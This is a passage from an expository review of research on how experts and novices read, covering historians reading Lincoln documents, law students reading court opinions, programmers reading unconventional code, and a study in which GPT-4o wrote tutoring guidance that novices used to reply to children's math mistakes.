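The second historian was confused almost immediately. In the first two documents, Lincoln's rival Stephen Douglas accuses him of believing in the equality of the races, and Lincoln replies that he does not want political and social equality but that Black people have the natural rights listed in the Declaration of Independence. The historian noticed that a natural right to liberty should rule out slavery, but left the contradiction unresolved.

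He began to make progress with the fifth document, in which John Bell Robinson argues that God meant Africans to be slaves. This made him wonder what Lincoln had said about God, and in one long comment he went back to earlier documents eight times to find out. Douglas had claimed that Lincoln believed in a God-given equality. Lincoln's reply appealed only to the Declaration and natural rights. In a letter to his friend Mary Speed, Lincoln did mention God, but as someone who makes terrible conditions bearable. The historian concluded that Robinson used God to justify slavery while Lincoln argued from natural rights. This was close to the interpretation the specialist had started with.

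There were other things the second historian could not work out from the documents. One document is Lincoln's August 1862 address to a group of free Black men about founding a colony in Central America. The specialist knew that Lincoln had already decided on emancipation by then and was waiting for a military victory before announcing it. The second historian remarked that Europeans had died in great numbers in such climates. Comparing the seven documents could not have shown him what Lincoln had told his cabinet. He was also baffled by the phrase "capable of thinking like White men" in the same address. The specialist took "White" to mean "free" and proposed checking whether abolitionists of the time used the word that way.

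In an earlier study, 14 college students training to be teachers read the same documents. Some took Lincoln's words at face value. They saw little use in Robinson's text, which helped the second historian interpret Lincoln's views, or in one by the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, because neither mentioned Lincoln. The more careful readers saw that his words needed a context but supplied it from their own time, explaining his inconsistencies by referring to speechwriters and press conferences. The students seem to have read "Lincoln's views" as a request to look at what Lincoln said, while the historian understood it as a question about the range of opinions Lincoln was choosing from.

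Some of what the second historian knew could go on a convention sheet, such as that a document can matter without mentioning the reader's subject, and that a word may have meant something else in 1862. But a sheet would not teach readers to keep eight cross-references in mind while confused, which looks like a practiced skill. Wineburg compares him to a number theorist in a study by the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld. Given a geometry problem of a kind he had not studied in years, the number theorist muttered that he didn't know where to start, and then solved it, while college students who knew more of the relevant geometry could not. Historians' conventions about sources don't help with geometry, so some of what helps experts with unfamiliar problems must be something else, perhaps patience with being stuck.

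The Lincoln study has only two participants. Wineburg reports significance tests on some of the counts, but the tests compare comments from two transcripts, so they cannot show how specialists and other historians differ in general.

### Whether students need more facts

Wineburg was arguing against a well-known book, Diane Ravitch and Chester Finn's *What Do Our 17-Year-Olds Know?*, which reported on a national test that 7,812 students took in 1986. *Students' Knowledge of History, Literature 'Shameful,' National Assessment Indicates* (Rothman, 1987) reports that the average student got 54.5% of the history questions right, and that nearly a third did not know that Columbus reached the New World before 1750. Ravitch and Finn wanted every school to teach a core curriculum in history and literature, and they complained that school reform had favored skills. They called it "fatuous" to think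 that students could reason about American history without knowing its basic facts, a line Meier quotes critically in *Are High School Students Dumb?*

In *Why Study History and Literature?*, Ravitch and Finn (1987) expect historical accounts to change as people challenge them, and deny that they want to hand down a fixed body of knowledge. They value shared background knowledge because it lets people "argue, debate, and disagree with one another". On this view, most students who cannot judge a source have not yet learned enough.

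Wineburg chose his students to test this. They had the facts that Ravitch and Finn found missing in others, and they still read the documents poorly. The problem, he writes in the American Historical Association essay, is that students "do not know what history is in the first place". His evidence is good support for the claim that facts are not enough, and Darrel's case shows that they can even mislead, but it is much weaker support for the claim that facts are unnecessary. The specialist needed four minutes to reach the issues that took his colleague 43, mostly because he knew more. Everyone in the two studies who had a historian's habits also had a great deal of general historical knowledge, so Wineburg could not observe how far the habits go by themselves. In the Lincoln paper he grants that tests of factual knowledge "serve an important function".

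### Sixteen readers and a partial replication

The Lexington study had only 16 participants, and researchers can't randomly assign people to become historians. The historians were older than the students, had far more education and had chosen a career of reading documents. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Judging trustworthiness is also a task that favors historians. Marino notes in a review for the Society for History Education that research on historical thinking relies heavily on judging how reliable sources are. The .65 shows that historians agree with each other, as a convention would lead them to, but not that their ranking is correct.

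*Studying and Using Multiple Documents in History* (2009) removes much of the difference in age and schooling between historians and high-school students by comparing 8 graduate students in history with 11 in psychology. The students read documents on two controversies about the Panama Canal and wrote an opinion essay on each. The two groups studied the documents in much the same way, but they differed in which types of document they found useful and in how they expressed and supported their opinions. Training in a discipline therefore seems to affect what people count as evidence and as a good argument, even among people with years of university education. It is less clear whether training also changes how they read.

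Students also differ in what they believe the task is. In *Epistemic beliefs about the value of integrating information across multiple documents*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues (2020) suggest that some see an assignment with several documents as an exercise in corroboration, while others see it as a search for the right answer. Across three experiments, a measure of these beliefs predicted how well students understood the documents, even after accounting for their beliefs about how simple and certain knowledge is. This is close to Wineburg's explanation, but understanding documents well may also lead people to better beliefs about them.

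Schools now teach these habits directly. A curriculum from Wineburg's group at Stanford starts each lesson with a question, such as whether Pocahontas saved John Smith's life, and teachers trained in the approach concentrate on sourcing, contextualization, corroboration and close reading (Education Week, 2012). In trials, students made gains in historical knowledge, reading comprehension and critical thinking, according to Stanford Magazine's *History Detected*. The habits are evidently teachable, but the lessons also supply historical material and regular practice, so the trials cannot show how much students would gain from being told the conventions alone.

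In *Historical Thinking* (2017), Cowgill and Waring repeated part of the Lexington study with the same documents and pictures, but without historians. Their participants were seven social studies teachers and six students at a highly ranked high school. The teachers were not teaching the Revolution at the time. The students had all passed the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a college-level test that includes an essay based on documents.

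The teachers each had eight documents to read but looked at the source first only three times in all, and the students never did. Both groups were better at corroboration, and compared accounts of who fired first, how many people died and when the fight took place. Only five of the 13 participants had doubts about the pictures. Two students justified their choice of picture by saying that it showed a bridge, as the documents described. Only one document mentions bridges, and it places them beyond Concord.

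The statistics in the paper are hard to use. Cowgill and Waring report a correlation of .837 between the teachers' and the students' rankings, but this compares groups, not individuals, so it has no bearing on Wineburg's .65 and .14. They also report that the groups differed significantly in how often they simply described what the pictures showed, but the test statistic (t = .463) is far too small for that. What participants said is more informative, and it helps with the question of age. The teachers were adults with degrees, and one had taught for 30 years, but they sourced documents hardly more often than the teenagers. Growing up and going to college do not seem to produce the habit, so the historians probably got it from their training or had it before they chose the profession.

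Teachers often went back to the source after reading and revised their opinion, which the students did less consistently. One student realized too late that a document he had attributed to the colonists came from a British officer, and said he should have read the citation first. When he read the novel, the same student was puzzled that something published in 1961 could describe a father being shot in the Revolutionary War. A teacher with a law degree, also reading the novel, considered how upset the son must have been and judged the passage "not a very trustworthy legal document".

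## Law cases and essay assignments: the same text read for different purposes

Wineburg gave people with very different educations the same instruction. James Stratman, a rhetorician who studies how people read law, instead gave first-year law students the same court opinions and varied their reason for reading them.

### Four reasons to read the same cases

Stratman (2002), in *When Law Students Read Cases*, had 56 students think aloud while they read three related opinions, the documents in which appeal courts explain their decisions. Each student received one of four scenarios. In the academic one, the student was preparing for class recitation, where a professor calls on students to explain the cases they have read. In the other three, the student had a professional role as an advocate for one side, an adviser, or someone concerned with policy.

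Stratman had analyzed the task beforehand and listed the problems of interpretation in the cases, some within one opinion and others between opinions. He then scored each transcript by which of these problems the student detected. In an invented example, one court might state that late appeals always fail. A second court, citing the first, might allow a late appeal because the clerk's office was closed, without saying whether it is making an exception or whether the rule was never that strict. A reader could summarize both opinions accurately and miss this question. That reader would have done well in most earlier studies of legal reading, which checked whether readers recovered the meaning of a case.

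Students in the advocate and policy roles detected significantly more problems overall than students preparing for class, and the advocates and advisers did significantly better than the class group on the problems Stratman considered critical. All were first-year law students, so the groups should have known about the same amount of law. The most likely explanation is that the students preparing for class could have noticed more but were looking for other things. Similarly, the college students in Wallace and Hayes's experiment could revise a whole text once someone told them to.

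All of these comparisons depend on the class group. Each scenario had about 14 students on average, and even random assignment can leave groups of that size unequal. If the class group happened to contain weaker readers, all three professional roles would look better for that reason alone.

Students who switched between the cases as they read also did better on every measure than those who read straight through. A professional purpose may prompt people to compare cases, or good readers may do it whatever their purpose.

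### Whether a role only makes people try harder

Preparing for recitation is a routine chore for first-year law students, but many of them came to law school to argue for clients. The roles may therefore have made students try harder without changing how they understood the task.

Stratman's results hint that effort was not the only explanation. The advisers had a significant advantage only on the critical problems, and the policy readers only on the full list. Extra effort should help with both. But in groups this small, a real advantage can easily miss statistical significance, so the pattern may mean nothing.

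Research on bias gives better evidence that a role changes what people take from the same material, at least when there is a side to take. In experiments that began in 1993, researchers randomly assigned students, some of them law students, to one party in a legal dispute, and the students' predictions of the outcome tended to favor their own side. If a role only made people concentrate, both sides' predictions should have moved closer to the right answer, but they moved apart. Advocates therefore do not read better in every respect. They may be good at finding the weak points in an earlier decision but bad at predicting what the next judge will do.

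None of this shows how much of Stratman's effect came from effort. An additional group, told to prepare for class with special care, would have helped answer that question.

The students preparing for class may not have misread anything, either. Professors commonly ask for the facts of a case, the legal issue, the court's decision and its reasons, so a student who reads for those is doing what the class requires. Stratman changed the request, whereas a novice who misreads a request has received the same one as the expert. His experiment therefore estimates how much it helps readers to be given the right purpose, which experienced lawyers supply themselves.

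### Reviewing documents without being told why

Mitchell (2012), in *Reading (in the Clinic) Is Fundamental*, describes how much lawyers bring to the documents that clients ask them to read. Clients then act on what the lawyer says. In a contract, the lawyer checks who bears which risks, which events let a party leave, and whether any obligations conflict. In a court opinion, a litigator looks for support for an argument, threats to it, and clues about the judge. Lawyers also look for what a document leaves out.

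Mitchell cites reports from practicing lawyers that first-year corporate lawyers are "largely clueless" about what people expect when asking them to review documents. These lawyers have finished law school, so they have general legal knowledge. But Mitchell notes that first-year law school casebooks look little like the contracts and bylaws lawyers use in practice, so some of the trouble must come from seeing such documents for the first time.

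Telling novices what to read for does not make them experts. In *The Analytic Classroom*, Pettys describes a later test that Stratman and three colleagues developed with funding from the Law School Admission Council. It reused Stratman's three cases, which concern a Pennsylvania rule on appeals from arbitration. The researchers told 161 first-year students at five law schools to read the cases as if preparing an appeal for a particular client, then asked them 14 multiple-choice questions. The 81 students in their second semester scored slightly worse than the 80 in their first. Both groups had the most trouble identifying useful questions that a lawyer could raise from the cases' ambiguities.

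The team later retested 63 of these students in their last semester, using three new cases about employee benefits. They had not improved, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that the second test was harder. Pettys takes this as a sign that law schools develop analytic ability less than they claim. The result also bears on the division between task reading and topic knowledge, because the students must have learned a good deal of law in the meantime and it did not help them with this task. They struggled even with a stated purpose, so they probably lacked a skill, and the researchers suggested that law schools may not give students much practice in it. The researchers also warned that both tests needed more work, and a test of 14 questions could easily miss a modest gain.

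Students do seem to learn which facts matter. In a small study at Hofstra that Pettys also reviews, ten entering students, ten second-years and ten third-years thought aloud about a possible fraud in the sale of a used car. The second-years and third-years were better than the entering students at identifying the relevant facts, but the third-years were no better than the second-years. This could be because relevance is partly a convention that students learn early, or because the last year and a half of law school teaches little.

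### What experts look at first

In 1987 the education researcher Mary Lundeberg compared eight law professors and two attorneys with ten people who were presumably good readers but had no legal training. All of them thought aloud while reading a judicial opinion. Oates, in *Beating the Odds*, reproduces Lundeberg's counts of what the readers in each group did.

| Behavior | Experts (of 10) | Novices (of 10) |
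|---|---|---|
| Noted what type of court decided the case | 9 | 1 |
| Looked ahead to the decision | 8 | 0 |
| Reread the rule of the case | 9 | 3 |
| Underlined | 6 | 5 |
| Made up hypothetical variations on the facts | 4 | 0 |
| Approved or disapproved of the decision | 10 | 1 |

Almost all the experts also began with the names of the parties, the date and the judge, but very few novices did. This closely resembles how Wineburg's historians checked a document's author before reading it.

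Some of these behaviors would be easy to put on a convention sheet. Anyone can look for the name of the court and the date. To use them, a reader needs to know that lower courts must follow higher ones and that a later decision may replace an earlier one, but one sentence can explain this. Rereading the rule is harder, because an opinion may never state its rule explicitly. Inventing hypothetical cases to test how far a rule extends seems to be a skill, and fewer than half of the experts did it.

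The widest gap in the table is in approving or disapproving of the decision. Oates counts this among the behaviors that legal knowledge is most likely to affect, and an informed judgment does require some. But people with no legal training often disagree with judges, so the novices' near-total silence needs another explanation. Steel, Galloway and colleagues (2016), in *Critical Legal Reading*, quote two legal writing scholars who think students feel inhibited because a judicial opinion is an exercise of power as well as an interpretation. On that account, some novices had opinions but thought it wasn't their place to offer them, and telling them that lawyers are supposed to argue with judges might have been enough to get them to do so.

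Teachers have built lessons on lists like this one. Lundeberg later tried teaching the experts' strategies to first-, second- and third-year law students. A course described in slides from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018) gave first-year students eight sessions and compared their first graded writing assignment with their last. The first session covered reading for a purpose and reading as an advocate or judge, and the second covered context and procedure. The other six covered skills such as finding the issue, drawing inferences and combining cases. Only the first two sessions come close to a convention sheet, so the course, like the Stanford history lessons, mixes conventions with practice.

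### Students with the same classes and different grades

Experts differ from novices in so many ways that comparisons among students can be more informative. Oates studied four law students who had entered through an alternative admissions program with similar college grades and similarly low scores on the law school entrance test. They had attended the same summer orientation and taken the same classes with the same professors. After one semester, two were in the bottom fifth of their class and two were in the top 15%. Oates had them think aloud while reading a few pages on false imprisonment, including a 1912 case about a woman who could not leave a religious sect's yacht because the sect's leader would not give her a rowboat. The results suggested a link between reading strategies and grades, though a sample of four is too small to establish one.

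Dorothy Deegan's 1995 study, which Oates summarizes, compared how 20 students from the top and bottom quarters of a first-year class read a law review article. The top students spent 58.9% of their time raising and solving problems about the text, against 40.3% for the bottom students. The top students spent 29.1% of their time noting details, paraphrasing and doing similar work, against 44.7% for the bottom students. *Legal Reading and Success in Law School* (Christensen, 2007) reports a similar link between first-semester grades and how first-year students read an opinion.

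According to ABA Journal's *Researcher Says Law Students Need to Learn to Read Like Lawyers*, Dorothy Evensen found that students with lower grades spent more of their time paraphrasing and rereading. Lundeberg's experts also reread more than her novices did, so rereading is not a good or bad habit in itself. The experts went back for particular things, such as the rule of the case, which is different from rereading a whole page because it made no sense. Telling students to "reread" would not make clear which kind of rereading to do.

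These findings fit the idea that better students understand the task better, but the causation could run the other way, since raising problems about a text is easier for someone who already understands it. Deegan's top students also solved more than twice as many of the problems they raised, an average of 14.8 against 6.3, which suggests that they had more skill as well as a different aim.

Christensen uses Stratman's term "skills deployment assumption" for the belief that students arrive at law school with complete literacy skills that transfer readily to legal texts. Bowman and colleagues assume something similar when they define non-experts as people who understand the task. Even the successful students in Christensen's study felt insecure about how they read, and most of the volunteers had hoped to discover secrets about legal reading by taking part.

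### What belongs in an essay

A written answer shows only what the writer thought worth including. In a 1984 study that Pettys reviews, the law professor David Bryden gave written legal analysis problems to entering and third-year students at three law schools. The third-years usually did better, but most of them still included little of what Bryden hoped for. Stratman later objected that Bryden had assumed the students hadn't thought of whatever they left out. A student might have considered the purpose of a statute and decided that it was not part of the question.

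Flower and her colleagues gave first-year college students the same assignment, to read some source material and write a statement drawing on it. Some students summarized the sources, some added opinions to a summary, some used the sources as a starting point for their own ideas, and others tried to organize the material around a concept of their own. Students form their understanding of a task, or task representation, from the wording of the assignment, their memory of earlier ones and a guess about the teacher. Two students can therefore disagree about which draft is better, even if both judge competently, because each is checking the drafts against a different interpretation of the assignment.

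In *The History Learning Project*, Díaz, Middendorf and colleagues (2008) studied the same problem from the teachers' side at Indiana University. They interviewed 17 members of the history department for 90 minutes each, asking where many students get stuck and what an expert would do at that point. Almost all the teachers mentioned misconceptions about what history is. Students believed that facts speak for themselves and that their job was to repeat memorized dates and events. Their essays summarized the reading or narrated what had happened, and one professor said this was the part they didn't need to explain.

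The same professor described students who had read a book critically, and could show it, but never set out an argument with its evidence. They assumed that the teacher had a right answer in mind and that they were safe if it appeared somewhere in their three to five pages. They knew the material and could analyze it, but they lacked the genre norm that a history essay has to take its reader through the reasoning. This is unusually clear evidence of a gap that lay only in how the students read the task.

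This evidence is also secondhand, since the researchers interviewed teachers about what students think. Teachers can see which essays fail but have to guess why. Some of the reasons they gave had little to do with conventions. A colleague who taught the history of the nineteenth-century American family said that students generally mastered the skills but sometimes lost them when the material challenged their own ideas of home. Others said that students were afraid to commit to an interpretation. Explaining what an essay requires would not remove that fear, and might make it worse.

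Geisler (1994), in *Literacy and Expertise in the Academy*, gives a general account of why students might know a subject and still write the wrong kind of essay. She argues that experts work in two "problem spaces", one for the content of a field and one for its rhetoric, meaning who is writing, for whom and why. In her example, a child is writing about dogs. In the content space, the child asks what dogs are used for. In the rhetorical space, the child asks what readers have heard about lately, remembers that everyone has just seen *101 Dalmatians*, and decides to write about dalmatians.

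On Geisler's account, students' understanding of content and of rhetoric develops at different times. Some students begin to think about content in abstract terms early in college, but most treat texts as containers of information until the end of college or graduate school, when they come to see that texts have authors who are trying to persuade somebody. Students learn this without direct teaching. Geisler blames the way professions grew in America, with schools teaching simplified content to everyone and leaving the rhetoric to those in advanced training.

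Her distinction resembles the one between topic knowledge and task reading, but her rhetorical space covers more than task reading. It includes the ability to apply abstract knowledge to a particular case, and one of her examples is trainee radiologists who misdiagnosed patients because they ignored the patients' histories. Those trainees presumably knew that a doctor wanted a correct diagnosis. They seem to have lacked skill, and a list of conventions would probably not have prevented their mistake.

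Geisler also doubts that students who reproduce the textbook have misunderstood their situation. Tests reward the content, and students sense that doing more with a text could lower their marks. A first-year who hands a history professor a careful summary is following a convention that worked in earlier classes, and may need convincing that it no longer works. American law students have already finished college, about when Geisler expects the rhetorical side to develop, so one of Stratman's professional roles might help a 17-year-old much less.

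## Programmers reading code that breaks the usual rules

The experiments with law students and first-year writers tested whether people improved when given something extra, such as a purpose or a few minutes of instruction. Researchers can also give experts material in which their conventions no longer hold. Computer programs are well suited to this because they can break programmers' conventions and still run correctly. The best-known study of this kind, Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), compared how well novice and advanced students handled conventional programs and unconventional ones that did much the same job.

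### Plans and rules of discourse

Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge beyond the programming language. One is programming plans, which are stock fragments of code for common jobs. A counter plan, for example, uses a variable that starts at zero and goes up by one each time something happens. A guard plan checks a number before the program does something with it that could fail, such as taking its square root. There are probably hundreds of these plans, and possibly thousands, according to *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming* (Davies, 1992).

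Rules of programming discourse are conventions about how to combine the fragments and name their parts. They include the following:

- A variable's name should reflect what the variable does. One of the odd programs stores the letter that comes last in the alphabet under the name LeastLetter.
- If the code tests for a condition, the condition must be able to come true.
- A program should not contain code that it will not use.
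- IF is for a step that happens only once, and WHILE is for a step that may repeat.
- A variable that starts with a value set in the code should also get its later values from the code, and not from the user.

Code that breaks these rules runs just as well, so the rules exist for human readers. In *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) call one of them an "unwritten rule of communication". A programmer who includes a check for negative numbers tells the reader that negative numbers may turn up.

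The rules of discourse are disciplinary defaults because they apply to any program. Plans are harder to classify. Knowing how to keep a running total is topic knowledge because it is a method, but always starting the total at zero is also a habit that other programmers count on.

### Two ways to average a list

The clearest example of the technique comes from an experiment with a single pair of programs. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, used programs that average a list of numbers. The user types the numbers one at a time and then types 99999 to mark the end. In plain pseudocode, the ordinary version is:

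```
sum = 0
[blank line]
repeat
    read num
    if num is not 99999
        sum = sum + num
        count = count + 1
until num is 99999
print sum / count
```

The odd version has no check for the end marker:

```
sum = -99999
[blank line]
repeat
    read num
    sum = sum + num
    count = count + 1
until num is 99999
print sum / count
```

Each participant saw one version and filled in the blank with the line they thought best completed the program. Nobody told them what the program was for.

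Suppose the user types 4, 8 and 99999. In the ordinary version, the missing line is "count = 0". The program adds and counts only the 4 and the 8, and prints 12 divided by 2, which is 6. The odd version also adds and counts the end marker, 99999, so the total has to start at −99,999 to finish at 12, and the count has to start at −1 to finish at 2. A reader who trusts the convention that counters start at zero will write "count = 0", and the program will print 12 divided by 3, which is 4. The program won't crash, and an inattentive reader could accept 4 as the average of 4 and 8. The only warning is the strange starting total on the line above the blank.

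The participants were 91 programmers who had completed at least two semesters of programming. Of the 47 who saw the ordinary version, 37 (79%) filled in the blank correctly, compared with 3 of the 44 (7%) who saw the odd version. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the table and the conclusions both show that the odd version was far harder. The odd version is shorter and simpler by the standard measures of program complexity, so length cannot be the reason.

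The three people who solved the odd version took nearly four minutes on average. The 41 who got it wrong took 2.42 minutes, hardly longer than the 2.26 minutes of those who got the ordinary version right. Most of the 41 seem to have written the usual line without noticing anything unusual. The published counts don't show what the wrong answers were, but Détienne reports in *Expert Programming Knowledge* that the experts in the 1984 study tended to give the conventional answer even when the program called for a different one.

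### What happened to the experts' lead

The 1983 experiment had no novices, so it could not measure a gap. The 1984 study did, using the same fill-in-the-blank task on several pairs of programs. In each pair, one version followed the usual rules and the other broke them. Both versions ran, and in most pairs they computed the same values. Davies reports that, over both kinds of program, the advanced students filled in 61% of the blanks correctly and the novices 48%. The difference was significant on the programs that followed the rules but not on those that broke them, where Davies describes the experts' performance as reduced to the novices' level.

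The experts' measurable lead therefore disappeared entirely. If the two kinds of program counted equally in the averages, a lead of about zero on one kind implies a lead of about 26 points on the other. That figure is approximate because the experts may have kept a lead of a few points on the first kind that was too small to be statistically significant.

Soloway and Ehrlich's second experiment tested memory and involved only professional programmers. They saw a program three times. After the first viewing they wrote down as much of it as they could remember word for word, and after each of the other two they added to or corrected what they had written. Each program had one version that followed the usual plan and one that didn't, and the two differed only in two critical lines. The programmers remembered more of the critical lines, and remembered them earlier, when the program followed the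 plan. Soloway and Ehrlich think that a programmer who recognizes a plan stores the program under it, so the lines that define the plan come to mind first, while in an odd program those lines are no more memorable than the rest.

Détienne describes an older recall study, from 1976, in which Shneiderman found that experts remembered programs better than novices did, but that this advantage disappeared when the lines were jumbled. A jumbled program has no meaning for experts to work out, whereas Soloway and Ehrlich's odd programs still had a purpose that a careful reader could find.

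### Why the method may overstate the role of conventions

The experts' lead must have depended on expecting programs to look a certain way, because they lost it on an odd program. If they had been ahead only because they knew more about Pascal, they should have stayed ahead, since all the facts about Pascal apply equally to such a program.

This is good evidence that experts rely on conventions, but weaker evidence about how much of their lead over novices comes from conventions. An odd program removes the help that conventions usually give experts, and also steers them toward a wrong answer. Suppose experts lead by 26 points on ordinary programs, with 16 points coming from conventions and 10 from other skills. On odd programs they lose the 16 points, and if trusting the conventions lowers their scores by another 10, they tie with novices, even though more than a third of their original lead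 came from other skills. Separating the two effects would require programs in which the conventions point to neither the right answer nor a wrong one.

Some of the tie between advanced students and novices may also come from programs that almost everyone got wrong. When 93% of advanced students get a question wrong, as they did with the odd averaging program, novices cannot do much worse. This probably explains only part of the result, because the 1984 averages cover other pairs as well and the overall scores were well above zero.

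### When two conventions conflict

In the 1982 paper, Soloway and Ehrlich describe a pair of programs that misled the novices instead. Each program prints ten square roots, with a blank in place of the line that gives the variable N a new value on each pass of the loop. The next line turns N positive if it is negative. This check is only useful if N can be negative, which suggests that N comes from the user. Nothing in the ordinary version contradicts this, but the odd version also sets N to zero before the loop, which suggests that the code will supply the later values. The two clues conflict, and a programmer has to decide which matters more.

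The more advanced programmers chose to read N from the user about equally often in both versions, but novices did so significantly less often when the clues conflicted. The novices had learned the simple rule linking a variable's starting value to its later ones, but they gave too little weight to the check for negative numbers. The advanced programmers also seemed to notice the conflict. They were faster than the novices on the ordinary version and significantly slower on the odd one, whereas the novices took about the same time on both.

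So experts sometimes keep their lead even when a program breaks a convention. Davies gives a pair almost identical to this one as an example of the 1984 materials, so the average from that study may combine odd programs that misled the experts with others that only slowed them down.

Novices also bring expectations to programming, and they may have to give up some of them to learn its conventions. Davies summarizes a study of loops by Soloway and two colleagues, in which programmers tended to follow the everyday order of getting a thing before dealing with it. The usual Pascal loop instead processes one value before reading the next, which was a major source of errors. Programmers wrote correct programs more often in a version of the language that let them read first.

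### Objections and later studies

One weakness is that Soloway and colleagues decided for themselves what counts as conventional, based on textbooks, articles about good style and their own experience of teaching Pascal. These are reasonable sources, but the researchers did not survey how programmers actually write. If the odd programs were unusual in ways the researchers did not intend, experts might have struggled with them for reasons other than the broken conventions.

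Davies makes a more basic objection, that Soloway's group confuses measuring plans with explaining expert performance. Earlier work had suggested that plans were specific to Pascal. He found in experiments that they apply to other languages too, but that only programmers with experience of design methods made significant use of them. Programmers without that experience were no worse at finding and correcting errors in general, so plans cannot be the whole of expertise.

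He also argues that having plans is different from knowing when to use them. Kay and Black found that people learning to use text editors already had well-developed plans at an intermediate level, but became experts only when they acquired rules for choosing among them. Davies regards the rules of discourse as programming's equivalent of these selection rules. On that view, a student could know the field's methods well before learning the conventions for when to use each.

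Researchers disagree about what experts look for first. Pennington (1986), in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, proposed that professionals first work out the order in which a program does things and only later what it is for. Someone who read the odd averaging program this way might well notice that it counts the end marker. Détienne's own work supports Soloway. She showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time and asked what they expected from the rest. When they saw that a variable named "I" held a whole number, they concluded that it was a counter and that a loop would follow. She identified 269 such inferences, which she reduced to 47 general rules. But Détienne also reviews evidence for the other side, including a study in which experts grouped pieces of code both by purpose and by how they worked.

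*Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993) gives a better idea of what experts gain from an ordinary program. Twenty students who had just finished a first Pascal course and 20 professionals with a median of seven years' experience studied a 135-line program for 15 minutes, then answered 11 questions about it from memory.

| Question | Experts | Novices | Significant difference |
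|---|---|---|---|
| Say what simple stock fragments do (out of 4) | 4.0 | 3.7 | No |
| Say what more complex stock fragments do (out of 4) | 3.7 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Describe the goals of the whole program (out of 7) | 6.15 | 5.50 | No |
| Match procedures to the ones they call (out of 7) | 6.03 | 3.40 | Yes |
| Recognize the same data under different names (out of 7) | 3.55 | 1.43 | Yes |

The theory of plans predicts the second row, since one semester is enough to learn the counter but not the more elaborate fragments. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because readers can't learn from the fragments they know that a particular program passes the same data around under several names. They have to trace this through the code. Recognizing the familiar parts quickly may leave experts more time for tracing, but the tracing itself looks like a practiced skill.

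### From finished code to requests

Participants in these experiments read finished code and did not have to interpret a request for work. They all received the same, fairly clear instruction to fill in a blank. A participant asked to write a program that averages a list would probably have started the count at zero and been right. The difficulty arose only because someone else had already written the rest of the program in an unusual way. The study shows that experts use convention to fill gaps in code. It is plausible that they fill gaps in a request the same way, but the two could differ. A programmer who is unsure about a request can often ask what the person wants, whereas the participants had only the code.

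Withholding the program's purpose may also have made the experts rely more on convention. Someone who knew that the program was meant to report an average could have tried it on two or three numbers and found that starting at zero gives the wrong answer. Programmers at work usually know something about what a program is for, but they can still misread it. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that maintainers, often under pressure to make a change quickly, can misunderstand code when they judge it only from local clues. The fragments that carry out a single plan may be pages apart, and a reader can mistake the part on the screen for something familiar.

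An oversight study could adapt the method to requests by including tasks on which the usual convention leads to the wrong result. These tasks would show when experts are relying on habit, but not how much novices gain from being told the convention, because experts' scores may fall by a different amount than novices' scores rise.

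## Novice tutors given experts' unwritten rules

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, came close to measuring what novices gain from being told a field's conventions. In a preregistered experiment, people who had never tutored math replied to children's mistakes after reading one of four sets of written guidance, or none. One set came from interviews with experienced teachers. A language model wrote another after reading the teachers' replies to children, and novices who read that set scored about as well as the teachers.

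### Replying to a wrong answer

The dialogues come from a chat-based tutoring service for schools in the southern United States, most of them serving low-income families. Each ends with a mistake by a child in first to fifth grade. In one, the tutor asks for the value of 15 − 6 and the child types "it is 11?" Participants had to imagine being the tutor and write the next message.

A reply to this request could give the right answer, ask how the child got 11, or suggest counting down from 15, and it could be brisk or warm. Almost any adult can subtract 6 from 15, so the participants knew the arithmetic they needed. They may not have known why children make particular mistakes, which is a different kind of topic knowledge.

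Cho and colleagues recruited 100 people online for each of five groups, excluding teachers and anyone who had tutored math. Between 37% and 55% of each group had tutored another subject. Each participant answered one practice dialogue and five real ones.

Everyone first saw three sample dialogues that ended with an expert's reply. In one, a child calls a five-sided shape an octagon, and the expert writes "Great try!" before explaining the prefixes. Attentive members of the group without guidance could have picked up some of the conventions from these samples, which probably makes the benefit of guidance look smaller than it is.

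### Interviews with teachers and a model's list

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the collection of dialogues and report the teachers' account in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. They used cognitive task analysis, the same family of interview techniques that led the surgeons to describe more steps. Two experienced math teachers rewrote tutors' replies to make them "more useful and caring", then met regularly with a researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Two more teachers tested the resulting framework, which has three steps. The tutor infers the type of error (a guess, say, or a careless slip), chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it. The strategy and the intention each have a list of ten options plus "other", with options such as "Provide a hint" and "Diagnose the mistake".

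For the other main account, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the dialogues to the language model GPT-4o, each with the original tutor's reply and a teacher's better one. They asked the model to extract the teachers' thinking process as a series of decisions, and it produced eight steps. GPT-4o also wrote two other lists for comparison, one without seeing any dialogues and one from the dialogues but limited to three steps.

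GPT-4o then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the teacher's score minus the novice's score on the same dialogue, averaged over the two criteria.

| Guidance | People | What it says about encouragement | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | – | 0.843 (0.126 to 1.561) |
| Teachers' framework from interviews | 87 | Two of the options on its menus | 0.429 (−0.277 to 1.134) |
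| Model's list, no dialogues | 85 | Steps 7 and 8 of nine: consider the child's confidence, choose a supportive tone | 0.482 (−0.242 to 1.207) |
| Model's list from dialogues, three steps | 94 | No step about it | 0.463 (−0.253 to 1.180) |
| Model's list from dialogues, free length | 91 | Steps 2 and 8 of eight: open by acknowledging effort, end with encouragement | −0.088 (−0.784 to 0.607) |

The eight-step list did significantly better than every other condition, beating the teachers' framework by 0.517 points. The other three lists were practically tied. It isn't clear that the teachers' framework helped, because its advantage of about 0.4 points over no guidance in a backup analysis was not significant at the 5% level.

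### Praise first, then the mistake

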